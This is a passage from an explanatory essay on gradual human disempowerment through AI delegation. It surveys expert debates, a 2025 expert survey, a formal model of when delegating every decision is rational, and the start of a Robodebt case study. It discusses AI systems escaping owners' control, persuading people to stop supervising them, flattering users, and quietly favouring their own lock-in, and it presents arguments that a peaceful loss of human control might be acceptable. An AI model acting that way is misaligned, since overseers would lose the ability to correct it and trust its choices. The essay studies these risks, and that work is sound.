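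Greenblatt does not object to delegation as such. If an AI system is loyal and more capable than the owner, she may do better by letting it make every decision than by only taking its advice. He cares about who ultimately gets to spend the profits. If some companies escaped their owners' control, everyone else could go to court, and those companies would have only part of the world's resources.

Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, had already replied similarly to Critch's story of the production web. Kosoy pointed out that the management systems in the story do not serve their own users and owners, which makes the disaster an ordinary failure of alignment. Christiano argued that AI chief executives aligned with their shareholders would notice that events were going badly for those shareholders and coordinate to change course.

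### Can people who stay in charge keep up?

Good advice would be of little use if everyone who kept control lost to rivals who had given it up. Under Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption*, people who keep control need not lose, because they could have their own AI follow, on their behalf, any strategy that an unaligned AI with similar resources could use to gain influence over the long-run future.

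Christiano allows for some loss of influence, because people also spend resources on things other than future influence. He imagines that unaligned AI has 1% of the world's resources and people have 99%. If the AI spends all of its resources on gaining influence and people spend a tenth of theirs, the AI's share of influence will be 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%. He regards this as a one-time loss that would leave people with most of the influence.

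One critic of Greenblatt described a contest between two teams, each made up of people and AI. Every week, the people in team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in team B ask for the same, provided they stay in charge. The critic expected that if only the more powerful team survived, it would be team A, and that its people would no longer be in power.

Greenblatt replied that team B's condition need not put it at much of a disadvantage. Its AI can pursue power exactly as team A's does, spend a tiny fraction of its resources on keeping people alive, and let them decide in the long run how to use the rest. He gave the example of two AI companies in a winner-take-all race, where company B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind company A to three months ahead. If making its AI loyal takes no extra work, company B wins about half the time. If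 it must stop for a month to work on alignment, it wins only when it started more than a month ahead (a probability of 2/6). If that month's work succeeds half the time, people keep control in 1/6 of cases. Greenblatt made up these figures for illustration, but they show how heavily his position depends on alignment taking little extra effort.

He thought the disagreement came down to whether staying in charge requires a one-time sacrifice or a continuing one. If one of two equal-sized companies gives up 10% of its size to secure human control, and both then grow at the same rate, it will always have about 47% of their combined output. If human control instead slows its growth to 9% a year while the other company grows at 10%, its share will fall to 39% after 50 years and 29% after 100, and keep falling.

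Both kinds of cost probably exist. Having a person approve every contract is clearly a continuing cost. The right to dismiss the AI, which Greenblatt relies on, may cost almost nothing until someone uses it. But that right is of little use once nobody is left who could run the company without the AI.

### Owners who know less than their agents

Shareholders already delegate decisions to managers. One of the paper's authors pointed out that shareholders have little idea what their companies are doing, and that many chief executives don't understand most of it either. A critic agreed but drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that people are still happy to buy shares because companies do something fairly close to what shareholders want. The critic added that if the owners of AI-run companies wanted to spend their profits on art, they could, as rich shareholders can now.

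In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson applies this reasoning to the whole economy. People would stop earning wages, but as long as AI systems owned nothing, all income would go to the people who owned capital. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition from newly made copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax anything above that. To spread the income more widely, Davidson suggests the state could give everyone some money, require them to invest it, and let them draw only the interest.

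Economists use *principal-agent theory* to study agents who know more than the people they work for. In an invented example of the usual result, an owner wants a job done that is worth 100 to her. It will cost the agent either 20 or 50, with equal probability, and only the agent knows which. If she offers 20, the agent accepts half the time, and she gains 40 on average. If she offers 50, the agent always accepts and she gains 50, so she offers 50. When the job costs only 20, the agent keeps 30 that a better-informed owner would not have paid, which economists call an *information rent*. The owner loses something by knowing less, but she still gains from hiring the agent.

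Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed this literature in 2020 to see what it implied about AI risk. The models in it predict rents of this kind, but few deal with a principal much less capable than the agent, and most assume the principal can enforce a contract. So the literature gives no particular reason to expect a catastrophe, but it can't rule one out. In the example, the owner's losses are limited because she knows what the job is worth and can decide not to have it done. An owner who could not judge the work, or whose company could no longer function without the agent, might lose far more.

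Kulveit, replying to Davidson, questioned whether ownership would continue to mean what it does now. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the country spends it. Property rights also depend on the state enforcing them, so people who lived on investments would need the state to keep enforcing theirs. Another reader thought that kings lost their power largely through violence or the threat of it, which resembles an AI takeover more than a gradual decline. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up power knowing what had happened to those who refused.

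Another reply was that a loyal AI adviser could not have overcome legal limits on investing. In 2025, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, three of the leading AI companies.

### Why loyal AI might not be enough

People who stop to take advice may be too slow. One critic argued that once AI systems can simulate a human meeting in seconds, an organisation that spends hours or weeks on a real one will not survive. Greenblatt answered that he does not expect people to review every decision, and that they only need to ask at some point whether they are about to lose their power. This is a good answer if a few large decisions settle who is in charge, but a weaker one if people lose control gradually through thousands of small decisions, because none of them would seem important enough to ask about.

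AI systems may also be loyal to an institution instead of a person. Companies and government agencies deploy most of them, and one of the paper's authors doubted that anyone is seriously trying to align current systems with individual people. Kulveit argued that if a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, the people in office will end up approving whatever the systems propose, and that if the systems serve one person, such as the president, the country becomes a personal dictatorship. Davidson asked why officeholders would not see the first danger coming and change the systems' goals. He also asked why an AI system that served the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people.

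Kulveit thinks leaders already serve their institutions more than they direct them. A chief executive who decided to shrink a profitable company for the public good would probably soon lose his job. But Kulveit's dilemma leaves out the possibility that different AI systems could answer to the government, the courts and the opposition, much as human officials do now. The success of this arrangement would depend on whether the weaker bodies could afford systems as good as the government's.

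One of the paper's authors argued that even people with perfectly loyal AI might fail to cooperate, in a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the paper. The author was unsure whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. Several small states in an arms race might each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still refuse to share power, because each fears that a complicated agreement would eventually leave it with none.

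The same author gave an analogy in which monkeys own a valuable forest next to a city and have loyal human advocates. The advocates can see what is happening, but they earn less than people who work only for themselves, so they gradually lose influence. Companies bid for the land and the government taxes it. Eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent. The author admitted that the analogy is complicated. For example, most of the city's people do not work for the monkeys, and Greenblatt could object that this represents a case where most AI is not aligned with any person.

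Davidson expects coordination to be fairly easy. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, and they deal with each other repeatedly, so each can punish a rival that breaks an agreement. But he describes an obstacle that loyal AI would not remove. Before one country's AI can trust a promise from another's, it has to inspect how the other system was trained. The other country won't allow this unless it is sure the inspecting AI will keep its secrets, and it can't be sure without inspecting that AI first.

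Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom": if people lack wisdom, an AI that satisfies their preferences will not create it for them. An example from the same exchange is COVID-19 testing, much of which American rules prevented in the early months of the pandemic. If half the officials had asked an AI how to permit testing, and the other half had asked how to follow the letter of the law and avoid embarrassment, testing might have remained illegal.

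Byrnes also found a gap in Christiano's reply to Critch that a disastrous outcome would prove the AI was not aligned with its users. A person can want incompatible things. A man may want both to keep smoking and to live to ninety, and an assistant that buys his cigarettes as asked may contribute to his death at sixty. Developers could build AI that gives more weight to the wishes people would endorse on reflection, but users would have less control over a system that steered them towards wisdom.

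Users might not choose truthful AI. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, Claude's users tended to approve of conversations that could distort their judgement. Davidson imagines AI companies responding to such preferences by no longer selling truthful AI, and then deluding themselves about what they sell. He doubts this would go far enough to hide an approaching catastrophe, because employees would have strong reasons to want the truth and could use honest versions of the AI internally.

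### Slow and limited delegation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute an earlier step in the argument, that most decisions will go to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, but companies must then turn them into products, and people and organisations must learn to use those products. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

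Narayanan and Kapoor expect delegation to be slowest where mistakes do the most damage. They examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. One reason for caution is that complex models can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. A tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat the sepsis.

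Narayanan and Kapoor's figures on everyday use are from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. AI agents have become much more capable since then, but Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because it is about how quickly organisations change. So the technical advances of 2026 do not by themselves refute the argument. Evidence that hospitals, banks and ministries had handed over their most important decisions within a few years would count against it.

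Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to limit what they delegate. They agree with Kulveit and colleagues that when a company requires staff to approve every AI decision, usually either the staff approve decisions without properly checking them or the company loses to less careful rivals. But they regard this as an extreme form of control. A company can also audit a system before using it, monitor it for unusual behaviour, restrict its access to data and money, and make its actions reversible. The haulage company could let its AI sign any contract below a certain value and keep the right to cancel within a week. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and overseeing them.

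They think market forces will bring most of this about, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly takes safety seriously, is ahead of its rivals, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But a car crash is visible, and regulators can trace it to one company. If a company's AI served customers well while its directors lost the ability to overrule it, no accident would put customers off.

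Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that markets sometimes fail in this way. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the costs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect sector-by-sector rules to work for AI too. They exclude military AI from their analysis, so they do not address the worry that governments will stop needing human soldiers.

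Gradual disempowerment can take decades, so it could still happen if adoption is slow. Slow adoption would mainly give people time to respond. Davidson argues that people will understand the problem much better once it starts to appear, and will have powerful AI to help them solve it. Mowshowitz doubts that they could act on what they learn. He thinks stopping companies and governments from using existing AI systems would take more coordination than pausing the development of those systems.

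Narayanan and Kapoor's view can be tested against their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They give little weight to experiments in which people have little to lose by being persuaded, such as those that ask participants to donate a £20 bonus to charity. The prediction about persuasion matters most for delegation, because an AI that could persuade people to act against their own interests could presumably persuade them to stop supervising it.

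In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales also doubts the more extreme forecasts. The most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and he considers the case for expecting this speculative. He does not claim to have shown that it won't happen.

### Would a peaceful loss of control be bad?

In a reply to Kulveit and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett questioned the assumption that human disempowerment is bad. He argued that the aristocrats who lost power in the industrial revolution were not necessarily worse off, and that most other people benefited. He said people could likewise gain from trade with AI systems that had different goals and more power. AI systems might also be *moral patients*, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. Most parents think it is good that their children grow up and pursue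 their own aims, and Barnett thinks people could see AI the same way, provided it acts peacefully and lawfully.

Barnett had objected to the word "disempowerment" in a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He complained that the paper's definition did not distinguish the case in which people receive less than 1% of all income but live very well. This would be an extreme case of relative disempowerment. If world income grew a thousandfold while the human share fell from 100% to 1%, people would have ten times their previous income.

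Ian Turner asked what people would have to trade once machines did almost everything better. Barnett replied that they could live on their property, as retired people do. Turner then pointed out that AI systems would probably be better investors and might end up owning all the capital. Suppose people and AI systems start with equal wealth, and people's wealth grows by 5% a year while AI systems' grows by 10%. After 99 years, people will have less than 1% of the total but will be about 125 times richer than at the start. Turner's reasoning about shares of wealth is right, but people may still be able to live well on their property, as Barnett suggested, provided the law continues to protect it.

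Barnett thinks the law could protect people from AI systems more powerful than they are. Any individual is already far weaker than the rest of society, yet the law protects individuals from murder and theft. Turner asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat. Barnett's comparison is weak here, since people uphold laws against murder partly because they each need the same protection. AI systems that had nothing to fear from people would need some other reason to respect human property.

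In *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025), Beren Millidge suggests several reasons why people might still do well in an economy run by AI. Such an economy might begin with existing property law, and human property would soon be too small a share of total wealth to be worth seizing. AI systems might also treat people well to show each other that they can be trusted. Even a small share of AI wealth could be enough for people. Rich societies now spend up to about 30% of GDP on welfare and about 0.1% on foreign aid, and a billionth of the resources in the observable universe would amount to hundreds of galaxies. But Millidge warns that a single AI system in control of everything would share nothing unless people had aligned it successfully, and that fierce competition among many AI systems could eliminate whatever they had set aside for humans.

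Millidge also argues that most people have hardly any power to lose. One person's vote, purchases and work make almost no difference to politics or the economy, yet most people are reasonably happy. It may not matter much to them whether the distant officials and bankers who affect their lives are human. This is true of individuals, but people also have power as a group, because their combined votes can remove a government. Millidge accepts that losing such collective power would be very bad for a unified humanity.

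Anyone who accepts a peaceful loss of control must believe either that people's welfare matters but their control over the future does not, or that the interests of AI systems also count and could make up for what people lose. The second belief also requires AI systems to have interests, and nobody knows whether they do. Some people who share Barnett's impartial outlook still reject his conclusion. In the 2023 discussion *Are we confident that superintelligent artificial intelligence disempowering humans would be bad?*, one commenter argued that human values are a better guide to what is impartially good than a random draw from all possible values. Mowshowitz has yet to see a plan for deliberately handing the future to AI that has much chance of avoiding human extinction.

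It may also matter who loses control. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it. Davidson defends handing decisions to AI because well-aligned AI could be less selfish and more competent than people, and he thinks it would serve human interests better.

### Control by a few people

The main disagreement is over whether people who formally own companies or run governments will keep real authority after AI has taken over the work. Greenblatt and Davidson expect they will, because loyal AI can protect that authority without requiring them to give up much. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition and the demands of institutions to leave them with only formal authority. Narayanan and Kapoor would say the situation is unlikely to arise soon, and Barnett would say it might not matter.

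Greenblatt and Davidson do not claim that ordinary people would keep their influence. Greenblatt worries that some people will use AI to seize much more power, and Davidson thinks that economic and political pressures could concentrate power in a small elite even if nobody set out to seize it. He guesses that everyone being disempowered despite successful alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Most people would be disempowered if they lived on payments from a few owners they could not influence, even though humans still ran the world.

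The remedies would differ, however. A law requiring companies to keep human managers would do little to stop a president or chief executive from using loyal AI to take power. Greenblatt said that most measures in the paper would not help against the dangers he considers more likely.

### What 272 experts thought

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. In late 2025 they ran three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. One of the risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which includes people delegating important decisions to AI.

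The experts estimated the probability that each risk would cause a catastrophe by late 2030, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. With no new measures, they gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability of at least 10%. If governments and companies took practical and cost-effective measures, every risk stayed at 5% or more, but only five stayed above 10%. Loss of human agency was not among those five, so its average estimate was between 5% and 10%. It was also not among the five risks the experts rated most severe without new measures, the lowest of which averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 5.

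The experts were more worried about the concentration of power. They put the probability that it would cause a catastrophe at 18% without new measures (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) and 11% with them, and 23.5% of them included it among the three risks that most concerned them. These answers fit Greenblatt's and Davidson's view that power is more likely to pass to a few people than away from everyone. But the category also covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so some experts may have been thinking mainly of inequality.

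Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of expert belief, not measured frequencies. Experts estimated probabilities only for risks within their own expertise, so fewer than 272 people rated each one. When told to assume practical measures, they may have imagined quite different ones. The estimates also depend strongly on how many deaths count as a catastrophe. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths instead of one million produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

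The study's 2030 time limit is a particular problem for estimating the risk of loss of agency. If firms and governments gradually hand over their decisions during the 2030s and 2040s, little of the harm will have happened by 2030, so an expert who fully expected it could still have given a low estimate.

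## When is it rational to delegate every decision? A formal result

Economists' models of delegation usually assume that an owner knows how her agent's interests differ from her own, but someone who delegates to an AI system may be unsure of both its goals and the quality of its judgement. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) worked out when delegation is rational under both uncertainties. They found that delegating one kind of decision can make sense even if the agent's goals differ a good deal from those of the person delegating, whereas delegating every decision requires nearly perfect alignment.

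In this analysis, whether it is rational to delegate every decision depends on the agent's alignment, its *accuracy* (how good its beliefs are) and its *reach* (the range of decisions and options open to it). The first case is an agent that has the principal's goals and faces the same decisions as she does, so only its beliefs differ from hers.

### Valuing an agent

The model begins with a list of possible states of the world. The principal doesn't know which state is the actual one, and she assigns probabilities π to them. The agent's probabilities can vary with the state, because the evidence it has seen can differ between states. The principal is therefore uncertain about what the agent believes as well as about the world.

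A decision problem is a set of options, each with a payoff in every state. If the principal decides alone, she takes the option with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of its payoffs weighted by her probabilities for the states. If she delegates, the agent chooses the same way, but uses its own probabilities. She *values* the agent if, for every possible decision problem, she expects to do at least as well by delegating as by choosing any of the options herself. This idea comes from Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021). Their paper, *Deference Done Better*, compares it to giving someone power of attorney. Benjamin Levinstein, of Anthropic and the University of Illinois, co-wrote both papers.

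The simplest example has two states, *a* and *b*, and the principal gives each a probability of 0.5. She must bet on one of them. A correct bet wins 1 and a wrong one loses 1.

| Actual state | Agent's probabilities for *a* and *b* | Agent's expected payoff from betting on *a* | Agent's expected payoff from betting on *b* | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | It bets on *a* and wins 1 |
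| *b* | 0.1 and 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.8 | It bets on *b* and wins 1 |

The principal expects 0 from either bet if she decides alone, but if she delegates, she wins 1 whichever state is actual. She wins because the agent, though never certain, always considers the actual state more likely. If the agent gave the actual state a probability of only 0.2, she would lose 1 every time she delegated.

Valuing the agent means being willing to delegate any decision to it, so gaining by delegating one choice between bets doesn't show that she values it. In this example she does, because in each state its probabilities are closer to the truth than hers. But suppose she had been 95% sure of *a* from the start, and someone offered her a bet that wins 1 in state *a* and loses 9 in state *b*. She would expect to gain 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50. The agent would refuse the bet, because it is worth taking only if *a* has a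 probability of at least 0.9, and the agent never puts it above 0.8. She would still gain by letting the agent choose between the two original bets, but she would no longer let it make every decision.

### Total trust

Nobody could check every possible decision problem one at a time. Dorst and colleagues found a condition on the principal's beliefs that is equivalent to valuing the agent, which they call *total trust*:

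E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t.

Here E(X) is the agent's estimate of X, and the left-hand side is the principal's estimate of X after she learns that the agent's is at least t. In words, if she learns that the agent's estimate of anything is at least some number, her estimate must become at least that number too. They proved that a principal values an agent with the same goals if and only if she totally trusts it.

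Part of the proof shows why even one exception to total trust makes it irrational to delegate every decision. Suppose the owner of a haulage company has an AI system that will estimate the profit from a new depot at either $1 million or $500,000, which she thinks equally likely. If she learned that the estimate was $1 million, she would expect only $800,000, so total trust fails. Now someone offers her $900,000 for the site. The system would build the depot if its estimate was $1 million and sell the site otherwise. By delegating, she therefore expects $800,000 half the time and $900,000 the other half, an average of $850,000, which is less than the $900,000 she would get by selling. An offer like this can be constructed wherever total trust fails.

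Total trust does not require the principal to copy the agent's estimates. If she learned that the agent in the table put *a* at 0.8, she would become certain of *a*. The agent may also doubt its own judgement. In state *a*, it gives a probability of 0.2 to a state in which it would believe something else. An older standard required the principal to adopt the agent's probabilities exactly, so it would not let her defer to such an agent. But total trust still covers every quantity, from tomorrow's rainfall to next year's price of diesel, and Herrmann and colleagues think people rarely have it in practice.

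Dorst and colleagues also proved that totally trusting an agent is equivalent to expecting its estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. They count a measure as reasonable if everyone who uses it expects their own honest estimate to score best. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends this result from separate estimates to a single score for all of an agent's beliefs. When goals and decisions are the same, whether to delegate everything therefore depends only on expected accuracy.

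### When goals differ

Now suppose the agent may have goals of its own. Imagine that the principal could learn exactly what it believes and wants, though not which state is actual. According to Theorem 3.4 in Herrmann and colleagues, she values the agent if and only if, whatever she learned about it, it would share all her strict preferences. In symbols, for any two acts *a* and *b* and every state ω,

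if E_π(u(*a*) | [ω]) > E_π(u(*b*) | [ω]), then E_ω(V_ω(*a*)) > E_ω(V_ω(*b*)).

Here u measures how good an outcome is for the principal, and V_ω measures how good it is for the agent. E_ω is the agent's expectation in state ω, and [ω] is the set of states in which the agent has the same beliefs and goals as in ω.

The proof shows that a single disagreement between the principal and the agent, over any possible decision, is enough to make it irrational for her to delegate every decision. Suppose that in some circumstances she would prefer *a* and the agent would prefer *b*. She could then face a choice between two options that differ only in those circumstances, where one leads to *a* and the other to *b*. The agent would choose the option that leads to *b*, which has a lower expected value for her than the option she would have chosen.

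For example, an AI system might share all the haulage owner's goals except that it will overpay by up to $10 for a parcel to arrive on time. On most shipments it makes the same choice she would. But if getting a parcel there on time costs $5 more than it is worth to her, the system will still pay, so it isn't rational for her to let it decide everything.

But she loses only $5, and Theorem 3.4 does not depend on the size of a loss. If the system saves her $100 on each of her other shipments, she will be better off delegating every shipment than delegating none. The theorem rules out being content to delegate each decision that could possibly come up, but not handing over everything as a package because the gains outweigh the losses. Herrmann and colleagues accept that delegation can be rational on average without being right for every problem. Whether the package is safe depends on whether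 the losses include a rare disaster, which the theorem can't settle.

The theorem also requires the available acts to include every combination of the form "do this if X is true, otherwise do that", and no real manager faces so many choices. The agent must also be certain of its own beliefs and goals. The agent in the two-state example is not, so Theorem 3.4 does not apply to it, although the theorem about total trust does. Herrmann and colleagues argue that if universal delegation is so demanding with a perfectly rational and transparent agent, it can only be harder with an opaque AI system whose preferences may be inconsistent. That is plausible, but they have not proved it.

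### A bet on rain

Delegating one kind of decision is much less demanding, as a bet on the weather shows. A ticket pays 1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent will forecast either 60% or 40%, and she considers it far too cautious. If it forecasts 60%, she will be certain of rain, and if it forecasts 40%, she will be certain of a dry day. She has to decide whether to delegate before she knows the forecast or the price. Her average gain at three possible prices would be:

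| Price of the ticket | She decides alone | The agent decides | She hears the forecast, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Whatever the ticket prices, delegating is never worse than deciding alone. She therefore values the agent for this kind of decision, even though she disagrees with it. After a forecast of 60%, for example, she would buy a ticket at 0.90 and the agent would not. The disagreement does no harm as long as the bets are only about rain. But suppose the bookmaker sells a ticket at 0.90 and cancels the sale unless the agent's forecast is 60%. She would be certain to win 0.10 whenever the sale went through, yet the agent would refuse the ticket. Once she has to delegate that bet too, she no longer values the agent.

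The agent and the principal have the same goals in this example, so it shows only that limited delegation can survive a difference in beliefs. It can also survive some difference in goals. Suppose the bookmaker pays the agent a commission of 0.10 per ticket bought. The agent will then pay up to 0.70 when it forecasts 60% and up to 0.50 when it forecasts 40%, and the principal still never does worse by delegating. But with a commission of 0.20, the agent would buy at a price of 0.55 whatever its forecast, and the principal would lose 0.05 on average by delegating at that price. For this one kind of decision, she can tolerate a commission of up to 0.10.

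The theorems compare delegating with deciding alone, without hearing what the agent thinks. The last column of the table shows an alternative they leave out, which is to hear the agent's advice and then decide. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues for treating an AI system's output as one piece of evidence, weighed with everything else one knows. For a perfect reasoner, honest advice that takes no time, effort or money to get is never worse than delegation, and here it is sometimes better. The case for delegating therefore has to rest on something else, such as advice being slow to take or the principal being unable to understand it. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make that slowness a disadvantage.

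### Reach

An agent may also face decisions that the principal would never have faced. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and goals, and each opens a box unless they expect to lose by doing so. Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to five.

| Box | Equally likely payoffs | Average payoff | Do they open it? | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Yes | Both |
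| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Yes | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | No | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Yes | Bob |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Yes | Bob |

If each person is equally likely to meet any box they have access to, Alice gains an average of 0.67 per box on her own and 1.90 if Bob acts for her. Bob also does better on the score Herrmann and colleagues use, which counts missed winnings as well as losses (−1.57 for Bob and −0.11 for Alice, where lower is better). Alice should therefore delegate even if Bob charges her 1.20 per box, which she would rather keep. She could even do better by delegating to an agent that tried to harm her, if his worst option for her was better than the best of her own.

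Delegation can also become worse when the delegate has more options. Suppose Bob gets access to a sixth box that gives Alice −20, and someone pays him to open it. Her average payoff from delegating to Bob falls from 1.90 to −1.75. Even a perfectly aligned AI system might leave her worse off if it entered high-stakes automated negotiations that she would have stayed out of and found only bad options there.

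To apply this test, the principal must compare her results on the decisions she would face with the agent's results on the decisions it would face. Alice can make this comparison because the table lists Bob's boxes. The owner of an AI system with abilities that no person has would have little experience for estimating which decisions it will face. A system's reach may therefore be both the strongest reason to delegate to it and the factor its owner knows least about.

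### Changing one's mind

The theorems concern a single choice by one person who can't later reverse it. An invented example shows why reversibility matters. Suppose an owner's own decisions are worth 2 to her each year, and an AI system's are worth 3. At the start of the second year there is a 20% chance that the supplier changes the system so that its decisions are worth −8 a year, and she would notice at once. If she makes all her own decisions, she gets 4 over two years. If she delegates and can take the decisions back, she expects 3 + (0.8 × 3) + (0.2 × 2) = 5.8. If she delegates and can't take them back, she expects 3 + (0.8 × 3) − (0.2 × 8) = 3.8, which is less than the 4 she would get by deciding for herself. The system is equally capable and equally aligned in both cases, so whether she should delegate depends here only on whether she can take the decisions back.

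Herrmann and colleagues mostly leave sequences of decisions to later work, but they sketch one extension in which the principal repeatedly chooses whether to delegate, records how well each choice turns out, and moves towards whichever does better. In their simulations, a standard learning algorithm settled on the right policy when payoffs did not vary too much. They note that learning by trial and error is less useful when the stakes are high. The sketch also assumes that the principal's own decisions stay equally good however rarely she makes them, which is doubtful given the evidence that clinicians became worse at detecting tumours unaided after working with AI.

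Practical proposals pay more attention to reversal. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, distinguishes tasks that can be undone, such as drafting an email, from those that can't, such as sending it. It recommends that whoever delegates a task be able to switch to another agent partway through. If an agent fails at a critical and irreversible task, the system should stop immediately or call in a person. The paper also suggests giving people some work that AI would otherwise do, so that they remain able to judge the results.

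### Many people, one system

A choice that is rational for each person may still be dangerous when millions make it. Suppose an AI system gives each user a benefit of 1 unit a year, but has a 1% chance each year of a failure that loses the user 10 units. Each user expects to gain 0.9 units a year, so each should delegate. If a million users each use a separate system, and the systems fail independently, about 10,000 users will experience a failure in a typical year, and the rest can insure or help them. If they all use the same system, there is no failure in most years, but about once a century it fails for all million users at the same time.

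The expected gain for each user is 0.9 in both cases, so the calculation Herrmann and colleagues recommend would lead every user to delegate. That calculation leaves out the extra harm of everyone failing at once, because no single user causes it. Tomašev and colleagues call dependence on a few underlying models a "cognitive monoculture" and warn that it could lead to cascading failures. An insurer or a regulator might have a reason to limit how many people rely on one system, even if each of them delegated sensibly.

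### Can limited delegations add up to a universal one?

A haulage company might hand its routing decisions to AI one year, its pricing the next and its hiring after that, each time for a good reason. Neither Herrmann and colleagues nor Dorst and colleagues say whether such steps can result in universal delegation, so any answer is an inference from their results.

One of the examples in Dorst and colleagues shows that trust on separate questions does not simply add up. Put in business terms, demand may rise, stay flat or fall, and the owner gives these outcomes probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. An investment will gain 29 if demand rises, lose 3 if it stays flat and lose 13 if it falls. Her adviser's probabilities depend on what is actually going to happen:

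| What demand will do | Adviser's probability that it rises | Stays flat | Falls | Adviser's expected payoff from investing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | 45% | 10% | 45% | 6.9 |
| Stay flat | 15% | 70% | 15% | 0.3 |
| Fall | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.6 |

The owner trusts this adviser on each claim taken separately, such as "demand will fall". Whenever she learns that the adviser's probability for a claim is at least some number, her own probability is at least that high too, and she would let it take or refuse a simple bet on that claim. But the adviser would make the investment in all three cases, and by her own probabilities the investment loses 0.26 on average, so she should not let it make this decision, which depends on several claims at once. An owner with good reasons to delegate each question separately would need a further reason to delegate the decisions that combine them.

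In practice, the effect of one decision on later ones may be a greater problem. Suppose an AI system that signs contracts slightly favours suppliers whose software works only with that system. This bias costs the owner $50 per contract, but the system otherwise saves her $500. After 200 contracts she is $90,000 better off, but she can no longer replace the system without replacing her suppliers. Each contract, considered alone, was worth delegating. A principal as rational as the one in the theorems would have counted the gradual loss of choice against delegating from the start, but a real one could easily miss it.

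Tomašev and colleagues propose delegating a task only if someone can verify the result precisely, and splitting tasks that are too hard to verify into smaller ones. This would catch a bad contract, but all 200 of these contracts might pass. They acknowledge a similar difficulty with deliberate misuse, where a harmful aim split into innocent-looking tasks may become visible only when someone combines the results.

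The standard for keeping an agent can also fall over time as the owner's own skills decline. Suppose her decisions were worth 10 each when she delegated them to a system whose decisions were worth 11. After some years without practice, her own would be worth only 6. If the supplier then replaces the system with a cheaper version whose decisions are worth 7, she is right to keep using it, although she would now be better off if she had never delegated.

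Limited delegations need not become universal. The owner could delegate a hundred kinds of decision and still choose which ones to delegate, and to whom. Her delegation would then not be universal, so it would not need the near-perfect alignment that Theorem 3.4 requires. But she has to be able to make that choice well, which requires a real alternative to the agent and some independent way to judge its work. If the agent keeps the only records of its performance, she will have to rely on it for that judgement too.

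## Robodebt: an automated government decision and its reversal

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government told about 433,000 people that they had been overpaid welfare and owed the money back. Software calculated these debts, which had no proper legal basis. The software behind the scheme, known as Robodebt, only compared two sets of records and did some division. The lawyer Raymond Sun noted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that it "was not technically an AI system". The case still bears on deference to AI because a government department treated the software's output as proof of debt, and people outside the department eventually made it stop.

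The fullest account comes from a royal commission, a public inquiry that can demand evidence. Catherine Holmes led the commission, which heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents. The commission's overview appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

### How averaging created debts

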